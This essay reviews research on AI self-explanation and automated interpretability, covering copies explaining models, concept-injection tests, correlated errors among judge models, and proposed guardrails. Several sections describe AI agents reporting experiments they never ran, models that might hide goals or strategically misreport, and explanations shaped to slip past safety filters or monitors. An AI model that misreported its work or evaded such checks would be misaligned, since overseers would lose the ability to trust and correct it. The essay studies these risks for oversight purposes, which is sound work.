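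The remaining advantage also doesn't require a model to observe its own computation. A model that relies heavily on cholesterol to reach a verdict will probably mention cholesterol in its explanation, because the same weights produce both the verdict and the explanation.

### A model, its copy and a stranger

What counts as privileged access depends on whom the model is compared with. Barez and colleagues compare it with someone who sees only its outward behaviour. Li and colleagues compare it with another model that has had the same training in explanation. If M is the target and N is any other model, and both learn to explain M's internal computations, the hypothesis is

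accuracy of M explaining M > accuracy of N explaining M

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a stricter condition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They say a model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of compute or less.

To test their version, Li and colleagues left the target unchanged and trained a copy of it. They call this self-explanation, but strictly it is a copy explaining the original. They trained explainers to give three kinds of explanation:

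- **Feature descriptions.** The explainer receives the direction of a feature and describes the text that activates it, for example "city names".
- **Results of activation patching.** The explainer predicts how the target's answer changes when an experimenter replaces an activation. For example, the target reads "Paris is the capital of" with an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer has to say whether the answer is still France.
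- **Results of removing part of the prompt.** The explainer predicts how the answer changes without, say, the hint in a multiple-choice question.

The correct answers came from existing feature labels and from experiments on the target. When the target was Qwen3-8B, the explainers predicted the exact outcome of the experiments this often:

| Explainer | Activation patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
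| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The copy of the target model beat the other model by 10 and 25 percentage points, but training made a much bigger difference than the choice of explainer. A different model that had been trained to explain the target did far better than the untrained target, which is the model people rely on when they simply ask a model about its own workings.

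For feature descriptions, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B as the target model and trained explainers on the features of a sparse autoencoder. They tested the explainers on new features, whole activations, and the difference between two activations. A judging model rated the descriptions of new features by their similarity to the existing labels. For the other two tests, the score is the correlation between simulated and real activations, multiplied by 100.

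| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target's copy | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The older Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, did as well as the target's own copy, so being the same model gave no measurable advantage over being a very similar one. The far more capable 70-billion-parameter model did badly. On whole activations, it did worse than a procedure that looked up the nearest training feature and repeated its label.

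Li and colleagues suspected that the large model had trouble reading the target's activations, because its own look different. They therefore ran both models on the same text and fitted a matrix Π that translates one set of activations into the other:

minimise ‖h_explainer − Π h_target‖

When training began from this matrix instead of a random one, the large model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8, closing 57 per cent of the gap to the copy. Much of the copy's advantage therefore seems to come from not needing a translation.

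### Does it matter if this isn't introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the copy's advantage follows from the architecture. The copy's layers already work in the original model's representational space, while a different model first has to learn how that space relates to its own. Similarly, a French speaker can summarise a French diary better than a cleverer reader who is still learning French, even if neither of them wrote it. On this view, the results are not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

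The experiments with the 70-billion-parameter model support this reply, but it doesn't obviously apply to the removal of hints. In that task the explainer receives only text, so it has no activations to translate, but the copy still led by 25 points, a wider margin than in activation patching. The copy can take a different shortcut here by working out how it would answer the question without the hint, since the target will usually give the same answer. Singh and colleagues call this self-simulation when they discuss a similar experiment. It gives the model information that an outsider lacks, but it requires only the ordinary computation needed to answer the question.

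The objection matters little to someone who only wants accurate explanations, as long as they can be tested, because a copy that correctly predicts the results of patching experiments is useful whatever the reason. The copy also needs little training data. With fewer than 1 per cent of the training features, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached 24 to 66 per cent of its final scores, which were lower.

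The objection matters more for questions that nobody has tested. A model that could monitor its own computation might be able to answer new kinds of question about it, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a copy trained to turn vectors into short labels. The copy also reproduces the faults of the labels it was trained on. Its success is no reason to trust the original model's descriptions of itself without this training.

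Training a model to explain itself changes its behaviour, but the explanations it learns from still describe its old behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that such a model can describe its changed behaviour better than the old behaviour it was trained to describe. The paper presents this as a possibly stronger form of privileged access. If the result holds more widely, researchers would not have to collect new explanations after every small change to a model.

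### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

Most research on self-knowledge asks models about their behaviour, which is easier to check than their internal states. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), as described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), trained a model to predict its own responses in hypothetical situations. It predicted them more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. *Looking Inward* also tested models without such training, and most of their self-predictions matched their own behaviour no better than another model's. GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters were exceptions, but only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly.

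Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 study by Plunkett and others the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, for instance between flats or refrigerators. Each person gave random weights to five attributes, and the model saw examples of their choices but never the weights. When the researchers asked the model how much each attribute mattered, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that drove its own choices. The correlation was only 0.10 for a model without this training, so the answers did not come from common sense about what people want. Training the model to report its weights accurately raised the correlation to 0.74 on types of choice that this further training had not covered.

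This comes fairly close to a model describing its own decision rule. But as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, training may also have stored facts such as "this person cares about price", which the model could recall without observing how it makes any particular choice. The rule is also a weighted sum of five attributes, which is much simpler than a procedure with several steps.

In other experiments, a model can do well without access to its internals. Researchers recorded a model's activations for sentences about everyday actions, used those activations to sort the sentences into two groups, and gave the model some labeled examples. The model could then often assign new sentences to the right group, which looks like awareness of its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the word vectors that enter the first layer. It matched or beat the model, so the words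 alone contained enough information to do the task. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common group.

Song and colleagues tested whether models know their own sampling temperature. This setting controls how randomly the software picks the next token. If the model gives token i the score xᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of that token is

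pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks the token with the highest score, while at a high temperature it picks unlikely tokens more often. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, described a model that correctly inferred its temperature from its own text, and counted this as a "lightweight" form of introspection. Song and colleagues compare it to a patient learning that he has a fever from a thermometer, which anyone else could read just as well.

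Researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and say whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always said "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. Other models, given the same sentence and told what the prompt had asked for, judged the temperature at least as well.

This is weak evidence against privileged access in general. All the judgements were about as accurate as guessing, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference. The temperature is also not part of the network's computation, because the software applies it after the network has produced its scores. A model could still have an advantage if it can detect that the text keeps departing from its own predictions. But a model that misses this clue may still have access to an intermediate result such as "Texas". According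 to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a separate study found no advantage for grammar either. The models' judgements of whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Injected concepts

An experimenter can directly test whether a model can report on its activations by changing them and seeing whether the report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. To get a vector for a concept such as "ocean", he recorded a model's activations when it was asked about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and added the vector to the residual stream while it answered.

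An answer counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought, had not yet mentioned the concept when it said so, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because an injected vector makes the model talk about the concept even if it hasn't noticed a thought. Without this rule, a model could succeed by reading the concept in its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. If its true rate of false alarms were 3 per cent, the chance of this would be

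0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the successes are very unlikely to be random claims. Injecting concepts also did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

Failures were more common than successes. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the models may invent details when they describe an injected thought. The study predates Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may perform differently.

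Singh and colleagues question what the successful answers show, because the activations in Lindsey's trials were unusual exactly when he had altered them. A model could therefore succeed just by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they did not alter its activations. They used open models because outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms, as Claude had, but they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had been manipulated. The models still could not tell the two cases apart when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer.

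A general sense that something is odd does not explain how Claude named the right concept, but the injected vector might, because it pushes the model towards the word. The model might say "yes" because it detects an anomaly and "ocean" because of the push, without representing that it has a thought about the ocean. Lindsey includes such a representation in his definition of introspection and says that he has not demonstrated it directly.

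Another of his experiments is harder to explain this way. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if Opus 4.1 had written it, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model said it was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. The answer may have come from a simple check of whether the word fitted what the model had been about to say, but even that check would use information that a reader of the text doesn't have.

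A similar experiment could test reports about abstract reasoning. The model would read examples of the ABA pattern, ending with the unfinished "ks, ixe". The experimenter would replace the output of the heads that predict the next variable with their output from an ABB prompt, so that the model is about to repeat "ixe" instead of "ks". Before the model writes the token, the experimenter would ask it which of the two items it was about to repeat. The answer "the second" would mean that its report depends on the altered activations, while "the first" would probably mean that it had reread the examples.

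Researchers can also train models to make such reports, as *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) does for simple internal signals. According to the paper, the components that detect artificial anomalies also help the model report naturally arising signals. This makes injection experiments somewhat more relevant to normal use. The paper does not claim to settle the question of privileged access, which it notes would require training a different explainer on the same task and comparing the two.

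### Could an unrelated or weaker model do as well?

If all capable models represented the world in the same way, it would hardly matter which one explained their workings. Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. In the weak version, networks that learn similar tasks arrive at similar algorithms but may encode them differently. In the strong version, the representations themselves converge on a common form. The weak version has good support, since similar features and circuits turn up in many models. The evidence for the strong version is weaker and relies on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

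The feature descriptions by Li and colleagues fit something in between. If the two large Llama models represented everything in the same way, apart from a change of coordinates, the matrix Π should have removed the whole disadvantage. It roughly did so on new features by one measure, with the aligned model's descriptions predicting activations as well as the copy's (scores of 45.2 and 45.1). A large gap remained on whole activations and on differences. More training examples or a more flexible translation might close it, or the target may represent some things that have no counterpart in the other model.

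There is less evidence on explainers weaker than their targets, the only kind available for the most capable systems. Li and colleagues did not test an explainer much smaller than its target. In principle, a weaker model could do well, because naming a state can be easier than computing it. For example, a model that cannot add reliably might still learn to recognise an activation that stands for "the sum is near 92". But a weaker model could not describe a concept it doesn't have.

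Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do may not need its activations. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents predicted a model's behavior in altered situations just as well from transcripts alone as they did with tools for reading activations, including activation oracles. But a transcript of Claude adding 36 and 59 contains only the answer and Claude's claim to have carried the 1, so anyone who wants to know how it adds still has to examine its internal workings.

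## How could a model's explanations mislead the people who rely on them?

Claude's false claim to have carried the 1 harms nobody, because the sum is right and researchers have a graph that contradicts the claim. A wrong explanation does more harm when someone uses it to decide whether a model is safe to release. The explanation may be an honest mistake that sounds convincing, and the models that check it may make the same mistake. The model that wrote it may have a reason to mislead. Training may have rewarded explanations for looking good rather than for being true. A safeguard against one of these problems may not work against another.

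### Convincing mistakes

A language model writes fluently whether or not it has any evidence, so a well-written explanation is no more likely to be true than a poorly written one. Research vocabulary can mislead readers further, because a reader who sees a number or the name of a standard method assumes that someone measured the number or used the method.

Models sometimes report experiments that nobody ran. Tan describes interpretability agents that reported ablation studies, in which a researcher removes a component to see what changes, although their code contained none. Others claimed to have validated a finding causally but had used checks without any intervention. One agent claimed to have validated a circuit but had only looked up whether a component was on a list, which doesn't test whether the circuit works. Bai and colleagues found a project that reported locating the circuit a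 model uses for unanswerable questions, but removing this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark from other sciences, gives an idea of how common such problems are. Nine agents each wrote one paper on each of 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and a language model checked the papers against the agents' code and files. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed, and by the benchmark's counts about half contained false claims of completed work. The agent built on GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the passing papers, while six of the other agents wrote none.

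Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number appeared in the files missed 87 to 95 per cent of these misattributions. A similar error in interpretability would be measuring an effect for one attention head and reporting it for another.

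One program checks whether the words around a number point to the right result. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified to the correct source. But it certified only 23 per cent of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to check the claim, not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

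These failure rates depend on the grader. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of the papers with different software, twice as many passed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, however, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) read all the code and model calls behind two agent-written papers and found no misrepresented experiments in the final versions. The agents had started with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results. Subagents invented or misstated results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. Two papers are a small sample, but telling a lead agent to double-check its subagents is an easy precaution.

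An agent can also mislead without writing anything false. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) warns that automated systems can go through many candidate results quickly and report the most favourable. Suppose a wrong explanation has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, and an agent tries 20 wrong explanations. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If an agent tests several explanations and reports only the one that passed, that explanation looks well supported even if it passed by chance. Readers need to know how many explanations the agent tried, and the final test should use data that the agent can consult only once.

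Even a correctly reported experiment can mislead if it would have given a similar result for a network that had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues showed this for feature labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to several other methods, including causal analyses. Its title refers to a study in which standard methods for analysing brain scans seemed to find responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. In *SAEBench* (2025), label scores were also only slightly higher for a trained model than for a random one, but most other measures clearly separated the two. A research agent could be tested by giving it a random network without saying so and checking how confident its report is.

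### When the judges make the same mistakes

Asking a second model to check an explanation is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose an explainer produces 1,000 wrong explanations, and a judge mistakenly accepts 8 per cent of them. One judge lets 80 through. If a second judge is equally good and its errors are independent of the first judge's, both accept a wrong explanation with probability 0.08² = 0.0064, so only about 6 get through. In general, if e is the error rate and ρ the correlation between the judges' errors,

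P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

If the two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.56, the probability that both miss a wrong explanation is 0.0064 + 0.0412 ≈ 0.048, so about 48 of 1,000 wrong explanations get past both. Of the 80 that the first judge misses, the second catches about 74 if the errors are independent, but only 32 at this correlation.

These values are realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right about 92 per cent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, although they come from three different companies. A common way to express the loss is the effective number of judges,

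n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is 1.4 for these three. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.56 ≈ 1.8. The formula describes how much the extra votes reduce random variation and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their nine votes were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they all agreed. Some of these questions divide people too, but Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only a small part of the gap.

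Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even if they came from different companies. Using a different type of judge doesn't seem to be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a cheaper, faster kind of model built for such decisions.

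None of these studies tested explanations of neural networks, so the correlation could be higher or lower for those. It may well be high, because an explainer usually submits the explanation it finds most convincing, and a similar judge will probably find it convincing too.

Explanations can also mislead when the explainer and judge are similar to the target. Suppose a feature in the target responds to any long, formal-looking proof, valid or not. An explainer that also mistakes length for rigour may label the feature "valid proofs", and a judge with the same bias may accept the label. Similarity helps a copy of the target interpret the target's activations, but it can also hide the target's mistakes.

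An experiment can avoid this problem if someone thinks of the right one, which here would mean showing the target a long proof with an obvious error. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of examples with trusted answers, which would show how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. They also found that strong and weak models make fairly different errors. Adding five small open models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strongest models alone, so gains in independence have to be weighed against losses in accuracy.

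### A model with a reason to mislead

The mistakes described so far have been accidental, but earlier experiments cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that language models under pressure can strategically misreport their own actions. Barez and colleagues describe two motives that could affect explanations. A model that has learned to please users may tell them what it expects them to like, and a model with goals its developers did not intend may hide those goals.

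Deliberate misreporting is harder to detect than accidental error because it would be concentrated in the explanations that matter most. An explainer could describe thousands of harmless features correctly and mislead people about only the few that reveal a dangerous goal, so its average accuracy would still be excellent. Barez and colleagues therefore say that self-reports cannot show that a model has no deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives, since a model with a hidden objective might deny it just as a model without one would.

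Encouragingly, the survey reports that models trained to disclose hidden objectives can do so with high accuracy. But measuring that accuracy requires already knowing the objective, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model does not know it.

A separate explainer model helps only if it doesn't share the target model's reasons to mislead, which is doubtful when the two had similar training. Barez and colleagues rate both self-explanation and automated interpretability as having low robustness to deception. But elsewhere they expect that a sufficiently capable agent with varied tools would make deception hard to hide. That is plausible, but it assumes the agent reports its findings honestly.

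The best protection is to rely on evidence that the model giving the explanation cannot write or edit. Ordinary software can record the raw results of each experiment, and someone else can rerun some of the experiments without telling the model in advance which ones. These checks don't reveal experiments that the model left out, so people also need to specify some of the tests themselves.

### Rewards for looking good

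A model needs no motive to produce misleading explanations if its training rewards them. Suppose people rate explanations and approve 90 per cent of the correct ones, 60 per cent of those that are wrong but confident, and 20 per cent of the answers that admit ignorance. If an explainer has only a 10 per cent chance of understanding a certain feature, the expected approval for guessing is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63

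compared with 0.2 for admitting that it doesn't know. Training on these ratings would teach it to guess, even though the raters prefer correct explanations.

Barez and colleagues expect ordinary training to produce misleading explanations, because rewarding helpful answers can encourage a model that cannot examine itself to make up convincing ones. They also say that models may learn to give explanations that sound safe and so avoid triggering safety filters. Training on an automatic score is not necessarily safer than training on human ratings, since natural language autoencoders are trained on such a score and still make false claims.

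A reward of 1 for a correct explanation, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a mistake would make guessing a bad strategy here, because a guess would have an expected reward of −0.8. But assigning these rewards requires knowing which explanations are correct. Experiments can supply some of these answers, as they did for the explainers that learned to predict the results of activation patching. Those explainers got no reward for a fluent but wrong prediction, though their training covered only what the experiments measured.

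The survey also warns of feedback loops, in which researchers use explanations to improve a model and then use the improved model to write explanations. Errors could reinforce themselves, and scores could rise without anyone understanding the model better. Similarly, if developers keep training a model until its explanations no longer reveal a problem, they might remove the problem or only the signs of it. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models will learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis. To notice this, developers would need at least one test that never influences training, even indirectly through decisions about which version of the model to keep.

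### Could understanding reasoning make models more capable?

True explanations can also be risky, because someone who knows how a model reasons abstractly may be able to make it reason better. Some of the experiments described above did this on a small scale, by moving an activation in Vicuna-13B or strengthening the features for an intermediate step in Gemma.

The usual reply is that oversight needs the same knowledge, because anyone checking whether a model applies a rule or relies on a shortcut, or whether it has recognised a test, has to understand how it represents these things. Barez and colleagues make a similar argument about attackers, who could use a published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests to get around the refusal. They see this as a problem for responsible deployment, not a reason to restrict interpretability research, because openness also lets independent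 researchers find mistakes.

I find the reply persuasive for the research described here, but incomplete. Models have become much better at abstract reasoning without anyone being able to explain how they do it, so keeping these mechanisms secret would probably slow progress very little. The balance could change if automated research starts to produce detailed recipes for better reasoning, because a company can use such a recipe without doing any oversight. The survey recommends weighing the harm before publishing details of safety-critical behaviour, and working with developers to fix failures in deployed models first. This advice fits an account of how a model refuses requests better than it fits a general finding about reasoning, which developers have no reason to fix.

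### What the proposed guardrails would catch

Barez and colleagues list four governance concerns about automated interpretability. One explainer can repeat the same error across every feature it describes. Removing people also removes their scepticism and knowledge of the subject. Apparent rigour can lead researchers to trust incomplete or flattering results. Feedback loops can reinforce errors. They propose five layers of guardrails but don't match the layers to the four risks discussed here, so the assessments in the table are inferences from how each layer works.

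| Guardrail | Reduces mainly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review a random sample, for instance 5 per cent | Convincing mistakes; blind spots that people don't share | Likely to miss rare, deliberate misreporting |
| Repeated explanations and causal tests | Unstable mistakes; with causal tests, also shared blind spots | Similar models can repeat the same error |
| Planted features designed to fool the explainer | Misreporting and manipulation | Covers only the tricks that auditors think of |
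| Stated confidence, known answers and error rates | Convincing mistakes and shared blind spots | Known answers may be wrong or memorised |
| Rules for regulators on validation, versions and scope | Overconfidence, and outdated explanations after retraining | Depends on the quality of the other checks |

Random sampling shows how differently a guardrail can work against different risks. Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 features and experts review 500 of them. If 10 per cent of all labels are wrong by accident, the sample will contain about 50 errors, which is plenty for estimating the error rate. If instead the explainer has mislabelled just 10 features on purpose, the chance that the sample contains any of them is

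1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

and the expert would still have to recognise the label as wrong. Barez and colleagues sensibly add that experts should not know which explanations come from the random sample, which ones an automatic check has flagged, and which ones have already passed other tests. Otherwise they may simply go along with the earlier verdict.

For self-reports, the survey proposes similar checks, including asking the same question in different words. This exposes explanations that change with the wording, but a false explanation can stay the same. Claude would probably describe carrying the 1 however someone phrased the question. The survey also calls for intervention tests, which are much stronger, because suppressing the features for the rough estimate would show that the answer depends on something Claude left out.

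The five layers protect least against training pressure. The survey names feedback loops as a concern, but none of the layers requires a test that is kept out of training. The layer with planted features even includes a suggestion to use the explainer's failures to improve it. That is reasonable, but auditors then need new planted features, since the explainer may succeed on the old ones only because it has learned them.

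In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much of the model an analysis covered, which would prevent many misunderstandings. If researchers examined 30 per cent of a model's computation and found no circuit for deception, one could still exist in the remaining 70 per cent. They also warn that tools can fail silently after deployment. For example, a monitor that watches a feature raises no error when that feature stops tracking its concept on new kinds of input. They recommend checking the tools on live data and combining them with tests of behaviour.

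An explanation that passes good checks can also still be incomplete. In one case the survey describes, a team explained the algorithm that small networks learn for a problem in group theory. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team then showed that both were incomplete. These were careful studies by people with no reason to mislead anyone.

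## How much work is saved, and what is still missing from a full account?

Most published figures on savings compare one automated step with an estimate of how long people take to do it. InterpAgent spent under two minutes on a search that had taken people about a day, but it found only two of the four neurons they had found. GPT-5 mini annotates an attribution graph for 5 to 60 cents, a task that may take a person an hour or two. Neither comparison counts the time people then spend checking the output.

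The gain in coverage is easier to see. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a fine-tuned explainer model to write descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They released hundreds of thousands of descriptions, more than anyone would write by hand. They report that the quality is similar to a human expert's, though only on automated metrics.

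No controlled measurement of the labour saved seems to exist. An experiment to measure it would ask two groups of similar researchers, only one of them using agents, to explain a behaviour that nobody has yet explained. The experimenters would record how many hours each group needed to produce an explanation that passed the same hidden tests. Without those tests, a group could finish early by accepting the first plausible explanation.

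### Which steps still need people

Saving time on one step can make little difference to a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and labelling components takes 40 of them. Even if labelling becomes free, 60 hours remain. In general, if a share p of the work becomes k times faster,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If 40 per cent of the work becomes 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.7 times as fast. A fivefold speed-up requires at least 80 per cent of the work to become faster.

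| Step | What programs and models can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour | Search many prompts for odd cases | Decide which cases deserve an explanation |
| Find the circuit | Rank components by their effect on an output | Choose prompts that isolate the behaviour |
| Label the parts | Describe neurons, features and heads in bulk | Work out the operation when a label only names a topic |
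| Test the account | Write and run experiments | Notice missing controls and misread results |
| Judge its worth | Check code, numbers and consistency | Decide whether the account answers the question, and what to try if it doesn't |

The steps in the middle of the table are the most automated, though finding circuits is automated mostly without language models. Choosing a behaviour to study seems to be the least developed step, since Patel and colleagues' search through 1,000 graphs yielded little.

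Both Goodfire and Chenhao Tan say that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing them. They offer this as an impression from their own work, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Human evaluators took 2.2 hours on average to check one project in the study by Bai and colleagues. At that rate, 30 projects a week would take 66 hours of reading, and doubling the number of agents would double the pile. What matters more is how many of the projects are sound. If t is the time to review one project and q is the share that hold up,

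review time per sound result = t / q

so if one project in ten holds up, each sound result costs 22 hours of reading. An automated reviewer can reduce t, but the one that Bai and colleagues built missed some of the problems people had found. Raising q would help as much, and that depends on whether agents can tell a promising line of research from a dead end.

### Sound engineering, rejected papers

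The best evidence on this comes from machine-learning research outside circuit analysis. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could neither remember the answers nor look them up. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far those personas can be controlled. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

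The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days each, $3,000 to spend on model calls, and rented GPUs. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans helped only with logistics, such as fixing a bug in the agent software, extending the deadline and asking for a more readable draft. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The engineering went much better than they predicted, but the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

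The agents' hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, concluded that no detector using the model's internals could do better, and never changed direction in the 110 hours that remained before the original deadline. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors whose question the agent was studying, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An interpretability agent would make the same mistake if it removed six attention heads, saw no effect, and reported that the model has no circuit for the task.

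More criticism would not have helped the agents much, because they lacked a sense of which objections were fatal. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing subagent never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. In its last review of the tabular paper, the subagent pointed out that the failure of six statistics doesn't show that every statistic would fail. But it listed such objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

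The AI reviewers rejected both papers, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues therefore do not conclude that AI reviewers can judge research.

A second run of the tabular question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, failed in similar ways. This agent found real data of the right kind, which the first agent had used only in its last experiments. But it used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

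Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The study's organisers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that self-improving AI is imminent. They also couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and more capable models have appeared since, so the low scores may soon be out of date. The method would still suit interpretability well. Testing an agent on a circuit that its discoverers have not yet published would prevent it from reciting the answer from memory, as Claude could with the indirect-object circuit.

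### What a full account would contain

A full account of a behaviour would be a procedure that people can follow, together with a map from its steps to parts of the network. Let M be the network and P the procedure. They should give the same answer to every relevant input x:

M(x) = P(x)

They should also agree after an intervention. If the activation a stands for the variable v, replacing a in the network should have the same effect as changing v in the procedure:

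M(x; a ← a′) = P(x; v ← v′)

Without this requirement, the school method of carrying the 1 would count as an account of how Claude adds.

The procedure for the ABA pattern fits in one sentence: find which earlier item the third one matches, and copy the item in that place. The three kinds of attention head that Yang and colleagues found explain much of how the model carries this out. The explanation still lacks the step that marks "ks" as the current A, and the same heads presumably do other things in other texts.

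MIPS, a program that Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues presented in 2024, comes nearest to a full account of a whole network. It turns a small trained network into Python code without using a language model, and it succeeded on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, asked to write programs for the same tasks, solved 30 but failed 13 of those that MIPS solved.

The networks are recurrent, which means that they read one input at a time and keep a memory, a vector h, that changes at each step:

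h_new = f(h, input)

To add two binary numbers digit by digit, a network has to remember only whether there is a carry. Suppose that after training its memory always lies close to one of two vectors. MIPS can call these 0 and 1, which turns the network into a machine with two states, and tabulate what the machine does. With digits a and b and carry c, the table has eight rows, and a search for simple formulas that fit all of them finds

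output = (a + b + c) mod 2

new c = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 2, and otherwise 0

These formulas are easy to write as Python. Nobody had to guess what any neuron means, since the search works on the table alone.

Large language models violate nearly every assumption behind this approach. The table grows exponentially with the memory, so a network that tracks 30 independent yes-or-no facts can be in 2³⁰ states, over a billion. A language model's activations don't settle into a few well-separated points, and a transformer can use everything in its context, which grows with each token. It also performs many tasks with the same weights, whereas each of the small networks had one task with known answers. Even on those networks, MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks, and it isn't clear that more human labour would have helped, because the procedure was already automatic.

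### Is there a short description to find?

Some of what a model knows has no short description. A model that can name the capital of every American state has to store 50 pairs, because no rule generates them. Abstract rules are easier to describe, since one sentence about the ABA pattern covers any tokens that fit it. But a model can use a long mechanism to carry out a short rule, as Claude does when it adds two numbers in a roundabout way.

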